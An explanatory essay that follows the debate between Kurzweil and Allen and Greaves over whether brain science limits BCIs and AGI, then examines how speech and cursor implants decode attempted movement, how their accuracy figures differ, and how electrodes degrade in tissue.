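# Are the technical objections to brain-computer interfaces and artificial general intelligence disappearing?

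## The claim and the objections it is meant to answer

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity and turns it into commands or speech, or that stimulates the brain to send it information. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. A BCI needs a living brain, and its builders mostly want to help people who cannot move, speak, hear or see, whereas an AGI would run on computers alone. For a long time, one reason sceptics doubted both was that nobody knew how the brain works, so nobody could interpret its signals or write a program to do what it does.

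Many people now hold that neuroscience and computing are removing the technical objections to brain-computer interfaces and artificial general intelligence. Others reply that many difficulties remain, and that overcoming each one reveals another. A technical objection is a claim that nobody can build a certain thing, or build it soon, because a specific piece of knowledge or engineering is missing. Whether anyone should build it is a separate dispute.

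### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's signals. Most of them signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second and travel along a fibre called the axon. The axon meets another neuron at a junction called a synapse, where an arriving spike releases chemicals that make the second neuron more or less likely to fire its own spike. Learning strengthens some synapses and weakens others. The brain also contains glia, cells that support the neurons and close in around foreign objects. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) used round figures of a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion connections for one human brain.

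Researchers can collect two sorts of data about the brain. A map of the wiring, or connectome, shows which cells could influence which. A recording of spikes shows what some of the cells did during a certain period. Neither yet explains how the cells together recognise a face or choose a word.

A BCI seemed to need such an explanation because it picks up spikes through small electrical contacts, and a program called a decoder has to turn them into the movement or word the person intended. To send a picture into the brain, an engineer would have to know which pattern of activity counts as that picture. The case for AGI was looser. If the brain is the only working example of general intelligence, the obvious way to build another is to find out how the brain works. Kurzweil presented the two as applications of the same research, since knowledge of the brain's methods would help engineers both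 design intelligent machines and connect brains to computers. One of the book's own examples fits this account badly. Kurzweil reported that in people with cochlear implants, which feed sound to the auditory nerve, the nerve reorganises itself until it interprets the implant's signal correctly. Because the nerve adapts, the engineers did not have to work out its code completely.

### The claim in its strongest form

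Kurzweil's book is still the fullest version of the optimistic case, and it is more careful than its reputation suggests. Kurzweil argued that computing power was "necessary but not sufficient" for machine intelligence. The harder part was what he called the software of intelligence, the organisation that makes a brain's hardware do anything useful.

Kurzweil's argument for getting that software starts with better instruments for studying the brain. He wrote that AI researchers had mostly ignored the brain because they lacked tools precise enough to build detailed models of human cognition. Those tools were now improving exponentially, with the resolution of brain scanning doubling every year and databases of brain measurements growing about as fast. Models were being built soon after the data became available. His main example was neuroscientist Lloyd Watts's simulation of a large part of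 the human auditory system, which had five parallel pathways, ran in real time, and could locate and identify sounds. Watts expected a meaningful understanding of brain function within two decades.

Kurzweil estimated that models of this kind, which reproduce what a brain region does, need about a thousandth of the computation required to reproduce every electrical detail of its cells. For a whole brain, that means 10¹⁶ calculations a second rather than 10¹⁹. From this reasoning, he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that a human judge could not tell it from a person. He also predicted that engineers would copy individual human minds into computers by the end of the 2030s, and that the "singularity", the point after which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond prediction, would follow around 2045.

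Apart from its dates, the claim is that shortages of instruments and computing power, rather than any deep mystery, kept people from understanding the brain, and that both shortages were shrinking at a measurable rate.

### Allen and Greaves: three routes, one brake

The reply that people still cite is *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They granted that something like a singularity might happen one day but denied that it was near.

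Allen and Greaves first objected to extrapolation. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that technical progress speeds itself up, so that the twenty-first century would bring "on the order of twenty thousand years of progress" at the 2001 rate. Allen and Greaves answered that this law is an observation about the past, not a law of physics, and that such laws "will work until they don't". Besides, the trend Kurzweil could measure best was in hardware, and running today's software faster does not make it more intelligent.

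AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, reconstructs Allen and Greaves's argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015). It sets out three routes to cleverer software. Scientists could understand the brain in detail and write programs from that understanding, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

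They discussed understanding the brain at greater length than any other route. Scientific discovery, they wrote, stalls and then advances suddenly when somebody has an unexpected idea, and some of those ideas overturn what the field thought it had settled. AI Impacts lists the examples from neuroscience, whose timing no one could have predicted: the discovery of long-term potentiation (a lasting strengthening of synapses after use), of the columnar organisation of the cortex, and of the adult brain's ability to rewire itself.

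They then added the essay's best-known idea, the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories have to become more complicated. They thought the brain was an extreme case because evolution and environment have refined each of its structures and circuits individually, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors in regular arrays. They concluded that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", in a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes at length in *The Complexity Brake*.

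They argued that copying a brain runs into the same trouble, because a copyist needs to know how the parts behave as well as where they are. They compared this to simulating a bird's flight, in a passage that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough without knowing how everything works together. They also judged that AI research was far from building an equivalent from scratch and showed no sign of exponential improvement, and they expected the brake to apply there too.

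Allen and Greaves's argument is not entirely consistent. Their list of three routes suggests that a failure to understand the brain would leave two others open. But they also wrote that without a scientifically deep understanding of cognition "we can't create the software" that could start a singularity. If that is right, building from scratch was never a separate route. They asserted this claim more than they argued for it, and nearly all of the later dispute over AGI depends on whether it is right.

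The brake is a claim about rates, though people often hear it as "the brain is very complicated", which hardly anyone denies. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science called the brain "the most complex piece of active matter in the known universe". Complexity of that sort is a fixed quantity, which exponential progress would get through quickly. Progress can stay slow, however, if the work each step requires also grows exponentially. Suppose that research capacity doubles every year and that each new step of understanding takes twice as much work as the one before. The field then advances by exactly one step a year for as long as both trends last. If each step takes three times as much work, it advances by fewer than two steps every three years. Tools can therefore improve exponentially while understanding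 grows slowly and linearly, so pointing to better scanners does not by itself answer Allen and Greaves.

But they also did not show that the effort needed for each step rises that fast. AI Impacts complains that they described slow progress and a long way to go only qualitatively, and that nobody can derive "not by 2045" from such descriptions without comparable measures of achievement. A reader of Kling's blog argued that a good theory sometimes releases the brake, as when Newton simplified the motions of the heavens, which had looked hopelessly complex. Another reader answered that Newton had revealed previously unknown complexity.

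Neuroscientists and engineers who have worked with neural tissue have tended to agree with Allen and Greaves about the pace of progress. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015), Gerald Loeb, a professor of biomedical engineering, mocked the practice of combining exponential growth in electronics with exponential growth in brain science and extrapolating from the two.

### Kurzweil's answer

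Kurzweil (2011) replied within days, with some irritation, in *Kurzweil responds*. He pointed out that Allen and Greaves had borrowed the title of his 2005 book but cited only his 2001 essay, and had not engaged with the book's arguments. His complaint has some merit, because the book has a whole chapter of answers to critics, including one to the criticism that the brain is too complicated to model.

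Kurzweil's reply defends extrapolation with an analogy to gases, reprinted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011). He argues that no one can predict the path of a single molecule, yet the gas as a whole obeys the laws of thermodynamics very exactly. Similarly, he says, no one can predict a particular invention, but the overall price and performance of computing follow a smooth curve. To the objection that such laws work until they don't, Kurzweil answered that Allen had confused one technology with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes did stop shrinking in the 1950s, but engineers saw the end coming and worked harder on whatever would come next.

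The analogy works well for computing but much less well for brain science. A gas is predictable because its behaviour averages over an enormous number of small, similar events, and the price of a calculation likewise averages over the work of many thousands of engineers. A theory of cognition might depend on four or five ideas that nobody has had, and progress towards one has no agreed measure comparable to calculations per dollar. The blog's author, who leaned towards Allen, read Kurzweil as arguing that people will solve all the later problems because they have solved hard ones before, but added that this reading might be unfair. It is a little unfair, because Kurzweil also had an argument about the brain in particular.

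That argument starts from the human genome, which holds about 800 million bytes of information. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil's book estimates that it would compress to between 30 and 100 million bytes, less than a word processor of the day. The plan for growing a brain has to fit within that, apart from some information in the cell's own machinery, which Kurzweil thought too small to matter. Listing the brain's hundred trillion connections at even one byte each would take a million times more than 100 million bytes, so the genome must instead contain rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly. Kurzweil's favourite example is the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that contains more than half of its neurons. In his account, a few genes lay down a pattern of four cell types, and development repeats the pattern several billion times with random variation. The finished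 brain looks intricate in the same way as the Mandelbrot set, a mathematical picture that has detail at every magnification but comes from a single short formula. Kurzweil therefore called Allen's statement that every structure and circuit is unique "simply impossible".

Some of Allen and Greaves's wording suggests that every circuit in the brain has its own inherited blueprint, and this argument rules that out. But they also wrote that evolution *and environmental factors* refine each circuit. The genome does not limit how much experience adds, and Kurzweil conceded that experience adds a great deal (by a factor of about a billion, on the book's figures). His only reply was that an AI system can learn from experience too.

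A short recipe can also be hard to find. Someone who had only a picture of the Mandelbrot set, and didn't know that a formula generated it, might take a very long time to find the formula. In an earlier round of this dispute, which The NESS (2010) reviewed, the biologist PZ Myers and Kurzweil agreed that nobody could reverse-engineer a brain by reading its genome; one has to examine the brain. The argument from the genome therefore gives a reason to hope that the principles are compact, but little indication of how soon anyone will extract them.

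In his reply, Kurzweil denied any plan to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it, and described the aim as finding biologically inspired methods to speed up AI. Much of AI, he wrote, had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". That remark rather weakens the book's argument, in which brain science was to supply the missing software. It also contradicts Allen and Greaves's premise that the software needs a theory of cognition first.

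Both sides use birds as an example. Allen and Greaves asked what it would take to simulate a bird's flight. Kurzweil had noted in 2005 that aircraft fly without re-creating the physiology of birds. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, later built its argument on that observation, listing the differences between brains and artificial neural networks beside matching differences between birds and flying machines. Anatomy alone is not enough to simulate a bird's flight, but much of it may be unnecessary for building a machine that flies.

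### Copying without understanding

Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist writer, attacked the same premise differently. *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* (Cannon, 2011) responds to the neuroscientist David Linden, who had argued that understanding of the brain grows linearly while Kurzweil's curves rise exponentially. Cannon accepted that understanding grows linearly but denied that this mattered. In October, a few days after Allen and Greaves published, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) again argued that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. On this view, if scanning keeps improving and thought depends on the brain's pattern, not its material, then a sufficiently detailed copy will think, whether or not anyone can explain how.

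The logic is sound and would make the complexity brake irrelevant, since the brake acts on understanding, but "sufficiently detailed" is a difficult condition to meet. Allen and Greaves had said that a scan must capture what the parts do over time as well as how they are arranged in space. Cannon agreed, and saw no reason why scanning should not improve in that respect too, mentioning functional MRI. Functional MRI is a poor example because it follows changes in blood flow over seconds, in volumes of tissue that hold many thousands of neurons, while a single neuron's spike is over in a millisecond.

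Surprisingly, Kurzweil is closer to Allen than to Cannon on this point. His 2005 book grants that in theory one could copy a brain without understanding its overall plan, but adds, "In practice, however, this is unlikely to work." Recording everything is out of reach, so someone copying a brain has to decide, for example, whether the exact positions of certain molecules in a synapse matter, or their shapes, or only their overall levels. Deciding what to leave out takes a theory of what the parts are for. Cannon's approach therefore doesn't require understanding thinking, but it does require understanding which physical details thinking depends on. That may be much less to understand, though nobody in 2011 could say how much less.

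### Kinds of objection, and what can become of them

Almost everyone in this exchange agreed that the technology was possible. Allen, Greaves and Linden disputed when it would arrive. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, accepted that people might have superintelligent AI and uploaded brains in a century, but thought this less likely than enthusiasts do. Some critics do argue that the technology is impossible, and their objections need a different response.

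The best known of them comes from the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, who proposed that microtubules, fine structures inside neurons, perform quantum computation. Some readers concluded that no one could ever copy a mind perfectly, because no one can perfectly copy a quantum state. Gradual progress does not answer an objection that something is *impossible in principle*. Such an objection fails if its physical premise is false, or if the task does not require what it rules out. Kurzweil made both replies. He cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's view that the brain is too hot and wet for quantum computation, and argued that a copy need only be as close to the original as the original is to itself a minute later. He also calculated that if microtubules made each neuron a thousand times more complex, the growth of computing would make up the difference in about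 nine years, and that a factor of a billion would take about twenty-four. This calculation addresses a shortage of computing power but not a shortage of ideas.

Allen and Greaves's objection concerns *missing knowledge*: nothing forbids a theory of cognition, but nobody has one. *Missing engineering* is a different problem. When a surgeon puts electrodes into a brain, glial cells surround them and separate the contacts from the neurons. Kurzweil's book calls this a key challenge for implants and describes an attempt by Ted Berger and colleagues to develop coatings that would attract neurons instead of repelling them. Researchers know roughly what is wrong but need a suitable material.

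The word "disappearing" lumps together several very different outcomes. An objection is *solved* when somebody supplies the missing thing, as engineers did for the human genome once they had machines that could read DNA fast enough. It is *bypassed* when the missing thing turns out not to be needed. Chess is the standard example. People play largely by recognising patterns, but computers beat them by searching huge trees of possible moves, without anyone first working out how a grandmaster sees the board. An objection is *reduced* when the gap shrinks but still matters, as it would if a new coating halved the scar around an electrode. It is *standing* when the thing is still missing and still needed.

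The distinction people most often miss is between solving a problem and bypassing it. Chess programs could win without revealing anything about how grandmasters think, so they were no help to anyone who wanted to explain grandmasters. Similarly, an engineer who builds a general AI without brain science has bypassed our ignorance of the brain for that purpose, but a surgeon hoping to write a memory into a patient's cortex still has to find out what a memory looks like there.

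## How implants turn brain activity into speech and movement

For intentions to move and to speak, engineers have bypassed the objection that nobody can read a brain they do not understand. They train a program, called a decoder, on recordings of brain activity, each paired with the movement or words the person was attempting at the time. After learning from enough of these pairs, the decoder can recognise similar patterns in new activity without a theory of how intentions arise.

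Movement came first. BrainGate, a consortium of universities and hospitals, has been testing implants in people with paralysis since 2004, according to Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*. When a volunteer tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex, the region that sends commands to the muscles, fire even though the hand doesn't move. Pandarinath and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, used two algorithms to turn that activity into mouse movements and clicks. One, a Kalman filter, kept a running estimate of the cursor's movement and corrected it with each new batch of signals. The other estimated whether the person was trying to click. In *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis* (2018), three participants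 used their implants to operate an unmodified tablet.

Pointing at letters one by one is slow. In 2021 Frank Willett, Jaimie Henderson, Krishna Shenoy and colleagues at Stanford instead decoded the handwriting that a paralysed person was imagining. Each letter has its own pen movement, so the decoder could identify it directly. They reached 90 characters, or about 18 words, a minute, then a record for an implant of this kind (Goldman, 2023, *Brain implants, software guide speech-disabled person’s intended words to computer screen*).

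### From an attempted word to a synthetic voice

Speech is also movement, since saying a word takes a precise sequence of motions of the lips, jaw, tongue and larynx. In amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the nerve cells that control the muscles die, and many patients lose their speech although the motor cortex still produces the commands for it. A speech BCI picks up those commands. Casey Harrell, a former climate campaigner with ALS, has the speech BCI with the longest published record. He joined the BrainGate2 trial in 2023, aged 45. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how his BCI works.

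David Brandman, a neurosurgeon at the University of California, Davis, placed four electrode arrays in Harrell's left precentral gyrus, the strip of cortex that controls the muscles of speech. Each array is about the size of a baby aspirin and has 64 electrodes, 1.5 millimetres long, for a total of 256. This step depends on brain science more than the others do, because without a century of work on which part of the cortex moves which part of the body, a surgeon would have little idea where to put the arrays.

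The electrodes measure voltage 30,000 times a second. Software keeps only the fast fluctuations, where spikes show up. It counts how often the voltage at each electrode dips by more than 4.5 times its usual variation, and measures the total power of the fast signal. This produces two numbers per electrode, or 512 in total, every 20 milliseconds. For this step, engineers need to know that neurons signal with spikes and what a spike looks like in a recording. They do not need to know what any spike means, or even which neuron produced it.

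The brain activity then goes to a recurrent neural network, a program that works through a sequence step by step, carrying forward a summary of what came before. Every 80 milliseconds, the network uses the last 280 milliseconds of activity to estimate the probability of each of the 39 phonemes, or speech sounds, of American English. It also has an output for silence and a "blank" that means no new sound.

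Harrell's speech is very hard to understand, so nobody can mark exactly when he attempted an "s" or a "t" to train the network. The researchers avoid this problem with a method called connectionist temporal classification. They ask him to say a sentence shown on a screen, look up its phonemes in a pronouncing dictionary, and consider every possible alignment of those phonemes with the neural recording. Training adjusts the network to raise the combined probability of all these alignments. The network learns the whole relation between neural activity and sound from data. Because the signals drift, it also learns a separate correction for each day.

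Language models turn the phoneme probabilities into words from a vocabulary of 125,000. In outline, a search of this kind gives each candidate sentence W a score:

log P(sounds of W | brain activity) + λ · log P(W)

The first term measures how well the sentence fits the neural data, the second measures how likely it is as English, and λ sets the balance between them. While Harrell is speaking, a model based on how often short runs of words occur displays a provisional sentence. When he stops, a larger version of that model picks the 100 best candidates, and a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, rescores them. Nothing in this stage comes from neuroscience. A speech synthesiser can then read the sentence aloud in a voice that resembles Harrell's before the disease.

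Words appear on the screen about a fifth of a second after he tries to say them. Finalizing the sentence takes longer, typically 1.8 seconds with the newest network and more than five seconds for sentences of 20 words or more.

Harrell can also use the same implant, in his speech cortex, to move and click a cursor by attempting hand movements. Harrell and Card recall in *Living life through a brain-computer interface* that this surprised the field, because researchers had assumed that cursor control needed electrodes in a different region. Harrell eventually stopped thinking about his hand and moved the cursor by what he called intuition. The decoder still worked because it could learn relations in the data that nobody had predicted.

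### From one word in four wrong to one in forty

Pat Bennett, a former human resources director, was the participant in the study that brought speech decoding close to practical speeds. She could no longer speak because of ALS, but she could still walk and, with growing difficulty, type. In March 2022 Henderson implanted four arrays in her brain, two in each of two speech-related regions. Bennett then spent about 25 sessions of around four hours each repeating sentences from recorded telephone conversations, 260 to 480 per session. After four months the system was decoding her attempted speech at 62 words a minute, more than three times the handwriting record but well below the 160 or so of ordinary English conversation.

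Accuracy was poor, however. The word error rate was 9.1% with a vocabulary of only 50 words and 23.8% with 125,000. Willett told Goldman that this was a proof of concept, "not an actual device people can use in everyday life".

Harrell's first results came out a year later, in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024). On the first day, after 30 minutes of training, the system got 99.6% of words right with a 50-word vocabulary. On the second day, the researchers expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and after another 1.4 hours of training the system got 90.2% right. With more data, accuracy rose to 97.5% and stayed there beyond eight months after the surgery.

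Errors with the large vocabulary fell from nearly one word in four to one in forty. Better decoding explains only part of this drop. All four of Harrell's arrays were in the precentral gyrus, whereas Bennett's were split between two regions, and the disease had affected the two people differently. With only one participant in each study, the effects of decoding, array placement and disease can't be separated.

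### Two years at home

For the first nine months, Harrell could use the BCI only when a research assistant came to connect it, two to four times a week. On day 281 after the surgery, the terms of the trial changed to let his carers connect it. His use rose from 3.7 to 9.5 hours a day, and he used the BCI on 364 of the next 397 days.

By day 678 he had used it for 3,801 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, or 1,960,163 words, at an average of 56 words a minute. He could otherwise communicate at 6.8 words a minute through an assistant trained to interpret his speech, or at 6.3 with a mouse that he moved with his head. ALS News Today's *Researcher honored for AI brain implant that helps restore speech in ALS* reports a later total of over 2.7 million words.

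The abstract by Card and colleagues describes all 3,800 hours as use at home with no researchers present, but the total includes the early sessions with the assistant. Multiplying the average hours by the days of use gives roughly 300 hours for those sessions, which leaves about 3,500 hours of independent use.

"Independent" also means that Harrell uses the system without researchers, though he still needs his wife's help to set it up. She starts the computers, cleans the skin around the two metal sockets in his skull and plugs in the cables. Setup takes about 20 minutes, and he has then gone as long as 19 hours without further help. He works, sends 20 or 30 short messages a day, shops, makes video calls and reads to his daughter. Card and colleagues report that he stayed employed full time during the study, while he later described consulting part time.

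He needed the cursor as much as the speech decoder, because much of what people do on a computer is pointing and clicking. From day 358 he used it for about two hours a day. The researchers measured its performance in bits per second, which combines speed and accuracy. On a grid of small squares, he scored 2.90 with the neural cursor and 0.80 with an eye tracker. With larger squares the eye tracker did better, at 2.59 to the cursor's 1.67. So he used the eye tracker for the BCI's big on-screen buttons and the neural cursor for his own computer.

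### Why 99% and 92% are different measurements

UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* includes two widely reported accuracy figures from this study. The system scored over 99% word accuracy in controlled tests, and Harrell rated 92% of his everyday sentences as accurate or mostly correct. The first figure counts words and the second counts sentences, and they use different standards of success, so the seven-point gap does not measure a drop in accuracy at home.

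In the controlled test, Harrell read sentences off a screen, so the researchers knew what he was trying to say and could count every word the decoder inserted, left out or changed. In everyday use, only Harrell knew what he was trying to say, so he graded each sentence himself. The 92% combines the 53.3% of sentences that came out completely right the first time, the 12.9% that he corrected through the on-screen menus and the 26.1% that he rated mostly correct.

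"Mostly correct" is a lenient grade. In the supplement to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Harrell explained that he gives it when at least two thirds of the words are right. He thought most of the longer sentences in this group were 85 to 95% right. One published example reads "very decision because you will see so many jokes". The "correct" grade is strict, and a sentence did not receive it if he meant "cats" and the screen showed "cat".

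The two headline figures, 56 words a minute and 99% accuracy, also come from different ways of speaking, so they can't be combined. Harrell's accuracy was above 99% when he tried to speak aloud, at 30.6 words a minute. Speaking aloud tires him, and over time he switched to moving his face without making a sound. In tests of silent speech, he reached 49.7 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%. His everyday average of 56 words a minute reflects this faster, less accurate style.

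A rough calculation suggests that the decoder's word accuracy was probably lower in his everyday conversation than in the silent tests. His everyday sentences averaged 10.7 words. If errors occurred at random, a decoder with 99.2% word accuracy, the best result in the prompted tests, would get about 92% of sentences that long entirely right, and one with 96.5% accuracy would get about 68%. The actual share was 53%. Real errors come in clusters, so at either accuracy the share of entirely correct sentences would be even higher than the calculation gives.

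Several things could explain the rest of the gap. Harrell was sometimes tired, and conversation is less predictable than a set of test sentences. A serious bug in the decoder's background calibration went unnoticed until day 412, and the more accurate network arrived only around day 600, so earlier versions decoded most of the sentences. Harrell suspected that most of the completely wrong sentences came from his "obsession" with finding the exact right word.

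### How much of the accuracy comes from the language model

The decoded speech depends partly on the language model's guesses, not only on the signals from the electrodes. Willett told Goldman that if the network misidentifies some phonemes, the language model "can still take a good guess". Bennett's error rate was much lower when the researchers restricted the model to 50 words, although they also used a special list of sentences for that test. Harrell, who uses an implant, reported that the decoder works much better on longer sentences than on those of three words or fewer, because they give it more context.

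The journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports and the researchers' replies, says that when Harrell dozed off with the decoder running, the decoder sometimes detected speech that was not there and produced nonsense sentences. The researchers collected 3,714 "sentences" from times when he was apparently tired or asleep, compared with 139,364 from when he was alert. A system that selects words from an English vocabulary will turn noise into English words, so fluent output is not evidence that the person meant to say it.

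But a language model alone could not have produced these results. It can use the fact that "air" often comes before "conditioning", but the information that Harrell is hot and wants it turned on has to come from the electrodes. More direct evidence comes from around day 600, when the team replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the design used in large language models, and left the language models that choose the words unchanged. They credit the new network with cutting errors in prompted tests to below 1%, from 2.5% in the 2024 study. Asked whether he had noticed an improvement, Harrell answered "a resounding yes" and said it got more of the difficult words. The word search also finished sooner, probably because clearer phoneme probabilities left fewer candidates to consider.

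These observations cannot show how much of the 99% comes from neural evidence and how much from linguistic evidence. Such a split would not mean much, because the score combines both for every sentence. How the system fails matters more to the user. A poor letter-by-letter speller produces obvious typing errors, but a language model's errors tend to be plausible words. Harrell's example of a mostly correct sentence, about someone "creating a video game for killer whales," is good English. A stranger could not tell which word to doubt, so the speaker has to check the screen.

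### What one participant can show

All three referees praised the study and, after revisions, recommended publication, but they raised substantial points. One wrote that the study "does not present a major new scientific advance" and asked the researchers to separate the new results from those they had already published. The researchers replied that the new parts were the independent use, a follow-up more than twice as long, better speech and cursor decoders, and the features Harrell had asked for. The same referee pointed out that a person with ALS had used a BCI at home as early as 2016. That device had electrodes on the surface of the brain and detected only clicks, which made communication much slower.

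The referees also questioned the self-ratings. The researchers had told Harrell that the decoder would learn from the sentences he marked as correct, so careless marking would make it worse. He estimated that he pressed the wrong button less than 1% of the time. The researchers conceded they had no independent way to check his ratings. Outsiders cannot check them either, because the transcripts of his conversations have to stay private.

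Another referee objected that the equipment fills a rack of four computers, and that eye tracking often fails in late-stage ALS. The researchers answered that Harrell could run every menu with the neural cursor instead. But he almost never did, so the two years of data contain little evidence of how he would manage without eye tracking.

Harrell's two million words show that fluent speech can be decoded without a theory of language in the brain. One participant is enough to refute the claim that this is impossible, but not to show how often the method will work. Harrell had an unusually committed family and a research team that kept modifying the system for him. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha et al., 2026) describes designing the interface with a single user over a long period while trying to keep it adaptable for others.

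Results from other people are encouraging but much more limited. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* (2023), a different participant with ALS, who had electrodes on the surface of the brain, operated computer applications with six spoken commands. Median accuracy was 90.59% over three months without retraining, but recognizing six commands is far easier than decoding open conversation.

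In September 2026, the company Paradromics (2026) announced that a woman in her sixties with a motor neuron disease had spoken freely through its implant, which sends signals wirelessly through the skin. She answered open questions and talked to her grandchildren on the telephone. Paradromics quotes sentences that came out perfectly but gives no error rate, and companies tend to pick their best examples. The replication is also not fully independent, because the trial's lead investigator is Brandman, who operated on Harrell.

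### Sound without text, and words without movement

Harrell has said he wants the system to be portable and wireless, and to turn brain activity directly into a voice instead of going through text. His present decoder produces speech only after a sentence is finished, so he cannot easily interrupt anyone, and the synthesiser sets the tone.

In 2025, two groups published systems of that kind, which produce sound continuously while the person is still trying to speak. Littlejohn and colleagues described a "streaming" brain-to-voice device in *Nature Neuroscience*, and Wairagkar and colleagues, from the UC Davis team, described an "instantaneous" one in *Nature*. These decoders get less help from language models, because a system that has already voiced the start of a sentence cannot use the end to correct it, so more of the information has to come from the brain.

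The UC Davis group presented new results in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026), a 46-year-old man with ALS spoke through the implant with a delay of 10 milliseconds, and a reanalysis raised the intelligibility of his words to 94%. A 58-year-old woman, a trained singer whom ALS had gradually silenced, sang a musical scale. A brain-to-text system could not have done this, because text does not convey pitch. The reanalysis was an easier test than live conversation, however, and outside experts said the method still needed tests in real time. In September, Stoddard (2026) reported in *Brain implant restores gestures, speech for some paralysis patients through virtual avatars* on a BCI that may let paralysed people speak and gesture at once.

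Other researchers want to spare users the effort of trying to speak. The Scientist's *Brain-Computer Interface Lets Users Communicate Using Thoughts* explains that attempted speech tires people and limits how fast they can communicate. Science News' *New brain implants ‘read’ words directly from people’s thoughts* reported early attempts to decode internal speech, the words people say silently to themselves. Willett's team at Stanford then built a BCI that decodes whole imagined sentences, and published it in *Cell* in 2025. However, the high accuracies described above all depend on attempted speech.

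Inner speech also creates a privacy problem that attempted speech mostly avoids. People say things to themselves that they would never say aloud, and a decoder that cannot distinguish inner speech from attempted speech might reveal them. Paradromics reports distinct patterns of activity for attempted and imagined speech in its participant, which would help. But the company's chief scientific officer says it is still studying where the two overlap, and a difference in average activity does not guarantee that a decoder will classify every sentence correctly.

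### What current decoders cannot read

These devices do much less than headlines about reading thoughts suggest. An imagined sentence is still a sequence of particular words. The 41 possible outputs of Harrell's network are all sounds, silence or the blank, so it cannot represent a mental picture, a half-formed plan or the point of an argument. Even within language, the system cannot produce words outside its vocabulary. In the day 565 update, the researchers added an on-screen keyboard, partly because website addresses were difficult or impossible to enter by speech.

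More electrodes would not necessarily remove this limit. Decoders can work without a theory of the brain because researchers can label their recordings. They show Harrell a sentence or a target on a screen, he tries to say it or reach it, and they know what he was attempting. To decode free thought in the same way, they would need thousands of recordings paired with accurate descriptions of what the person was thinking. Only that person could provide the descriptions, and putting a thought into words might well change it. Researchers could ask volunteers to think about set topics, but a decoder trained on those recordings would learn to choose among the topics rather than follow an unprompted train of thought.

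The limit affects which patients implants can help. A person with ALS usually knows what to say but cannot move the muscles to say it. After some strokes, people have trouble finding words, so a decoder that reads commands to the tongue may have little to read. A technical objection remains for these patients, because engineers would probably have to record from regions that deal with words and meanings, and they know much less about where to put those electrodes or what labels to train the decoder on. Paradromics' chief executive, Matt Angle, says part of the company's study is to find out which brain areas handle which types of language information, and so which future patients might benefit from implants there.

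The devices may help reduce that ignorance. The Transmitter's *How BCIs reveal the speaking brain* (2026) presents long-term implants as a chance to study how speech arises in everyday life, which experiments of an hour or two can hardly capture. Sergey Stavisky, who co-directs the UC Davis laboratory, told UC Davis Health that Harrell's 3,800 hours are, as far as the team knows, by far the largest recording of one person's brain at the resolution of single neurons. His group is now using the recordings to study how the brain produces speech. Kurzweil had expected interfaces to follow from models of the brain, but here a working interface came first and is supplying the data for the models.

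## How long implants last and what the clinical trials show

Speech and cursor decoders depend on metal contacts that must keep working inside living tissue, which sceptics long doubted was possible. The brain reacts to an electrode much as a finger does to a splinter, and warm, salty fluid corrodes the metal. Engineers have reduced these problems but not solved them. In the longest-running trial, most of the implants that researchers could test gave useful signals for as long as the participants stayed in the trial. But nobody can tell in advance which implants will work well, and very few people have had one for more than seven years, while someone paralysed at 25 might need one for 50.

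### How an implant fails

Most of the evidence concerns the Utah array, the type of implant Harrell has. It is a small block of silicon with up to a hundred needles, each 1 to 1.5 millimetres long. Plastic insulation covers each needle except at the tip, which has a metal coating. Fine gold wires run from the array to a socket that sits on the skull and sticks out through the skin.

The damage begins at insertion, when the needles tear small blood vessels. Bjånes, Kellis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying physical degradation alongside recording and stimulation performance of 980 intracortical microelectrodes*, describe an earlier case in which researchers found signs of small bleeds, immune cells and overgrown glia around an array that had spent seven months in a person's cortex. The damage was associated with poorer recordings. Just after surgery, a contact's impedance, its resistance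 to a small alternating current, rises sharply, and background noise in the signal can take weeks to stabilise.

Inflammation then turns into scarring. Glia form a sheath around the needles, and the membranes that cover the brain can grow under the array and lift it. A spike's voltage fades within roughly a tenth of a millimetre, so a thin layer of new tissue can put a neuron out of range. The recorded spikes shrink, and some electrodes stop detecting any. In some monkey studies, membrane growth contributed to nearly 30% of long-term device failures.

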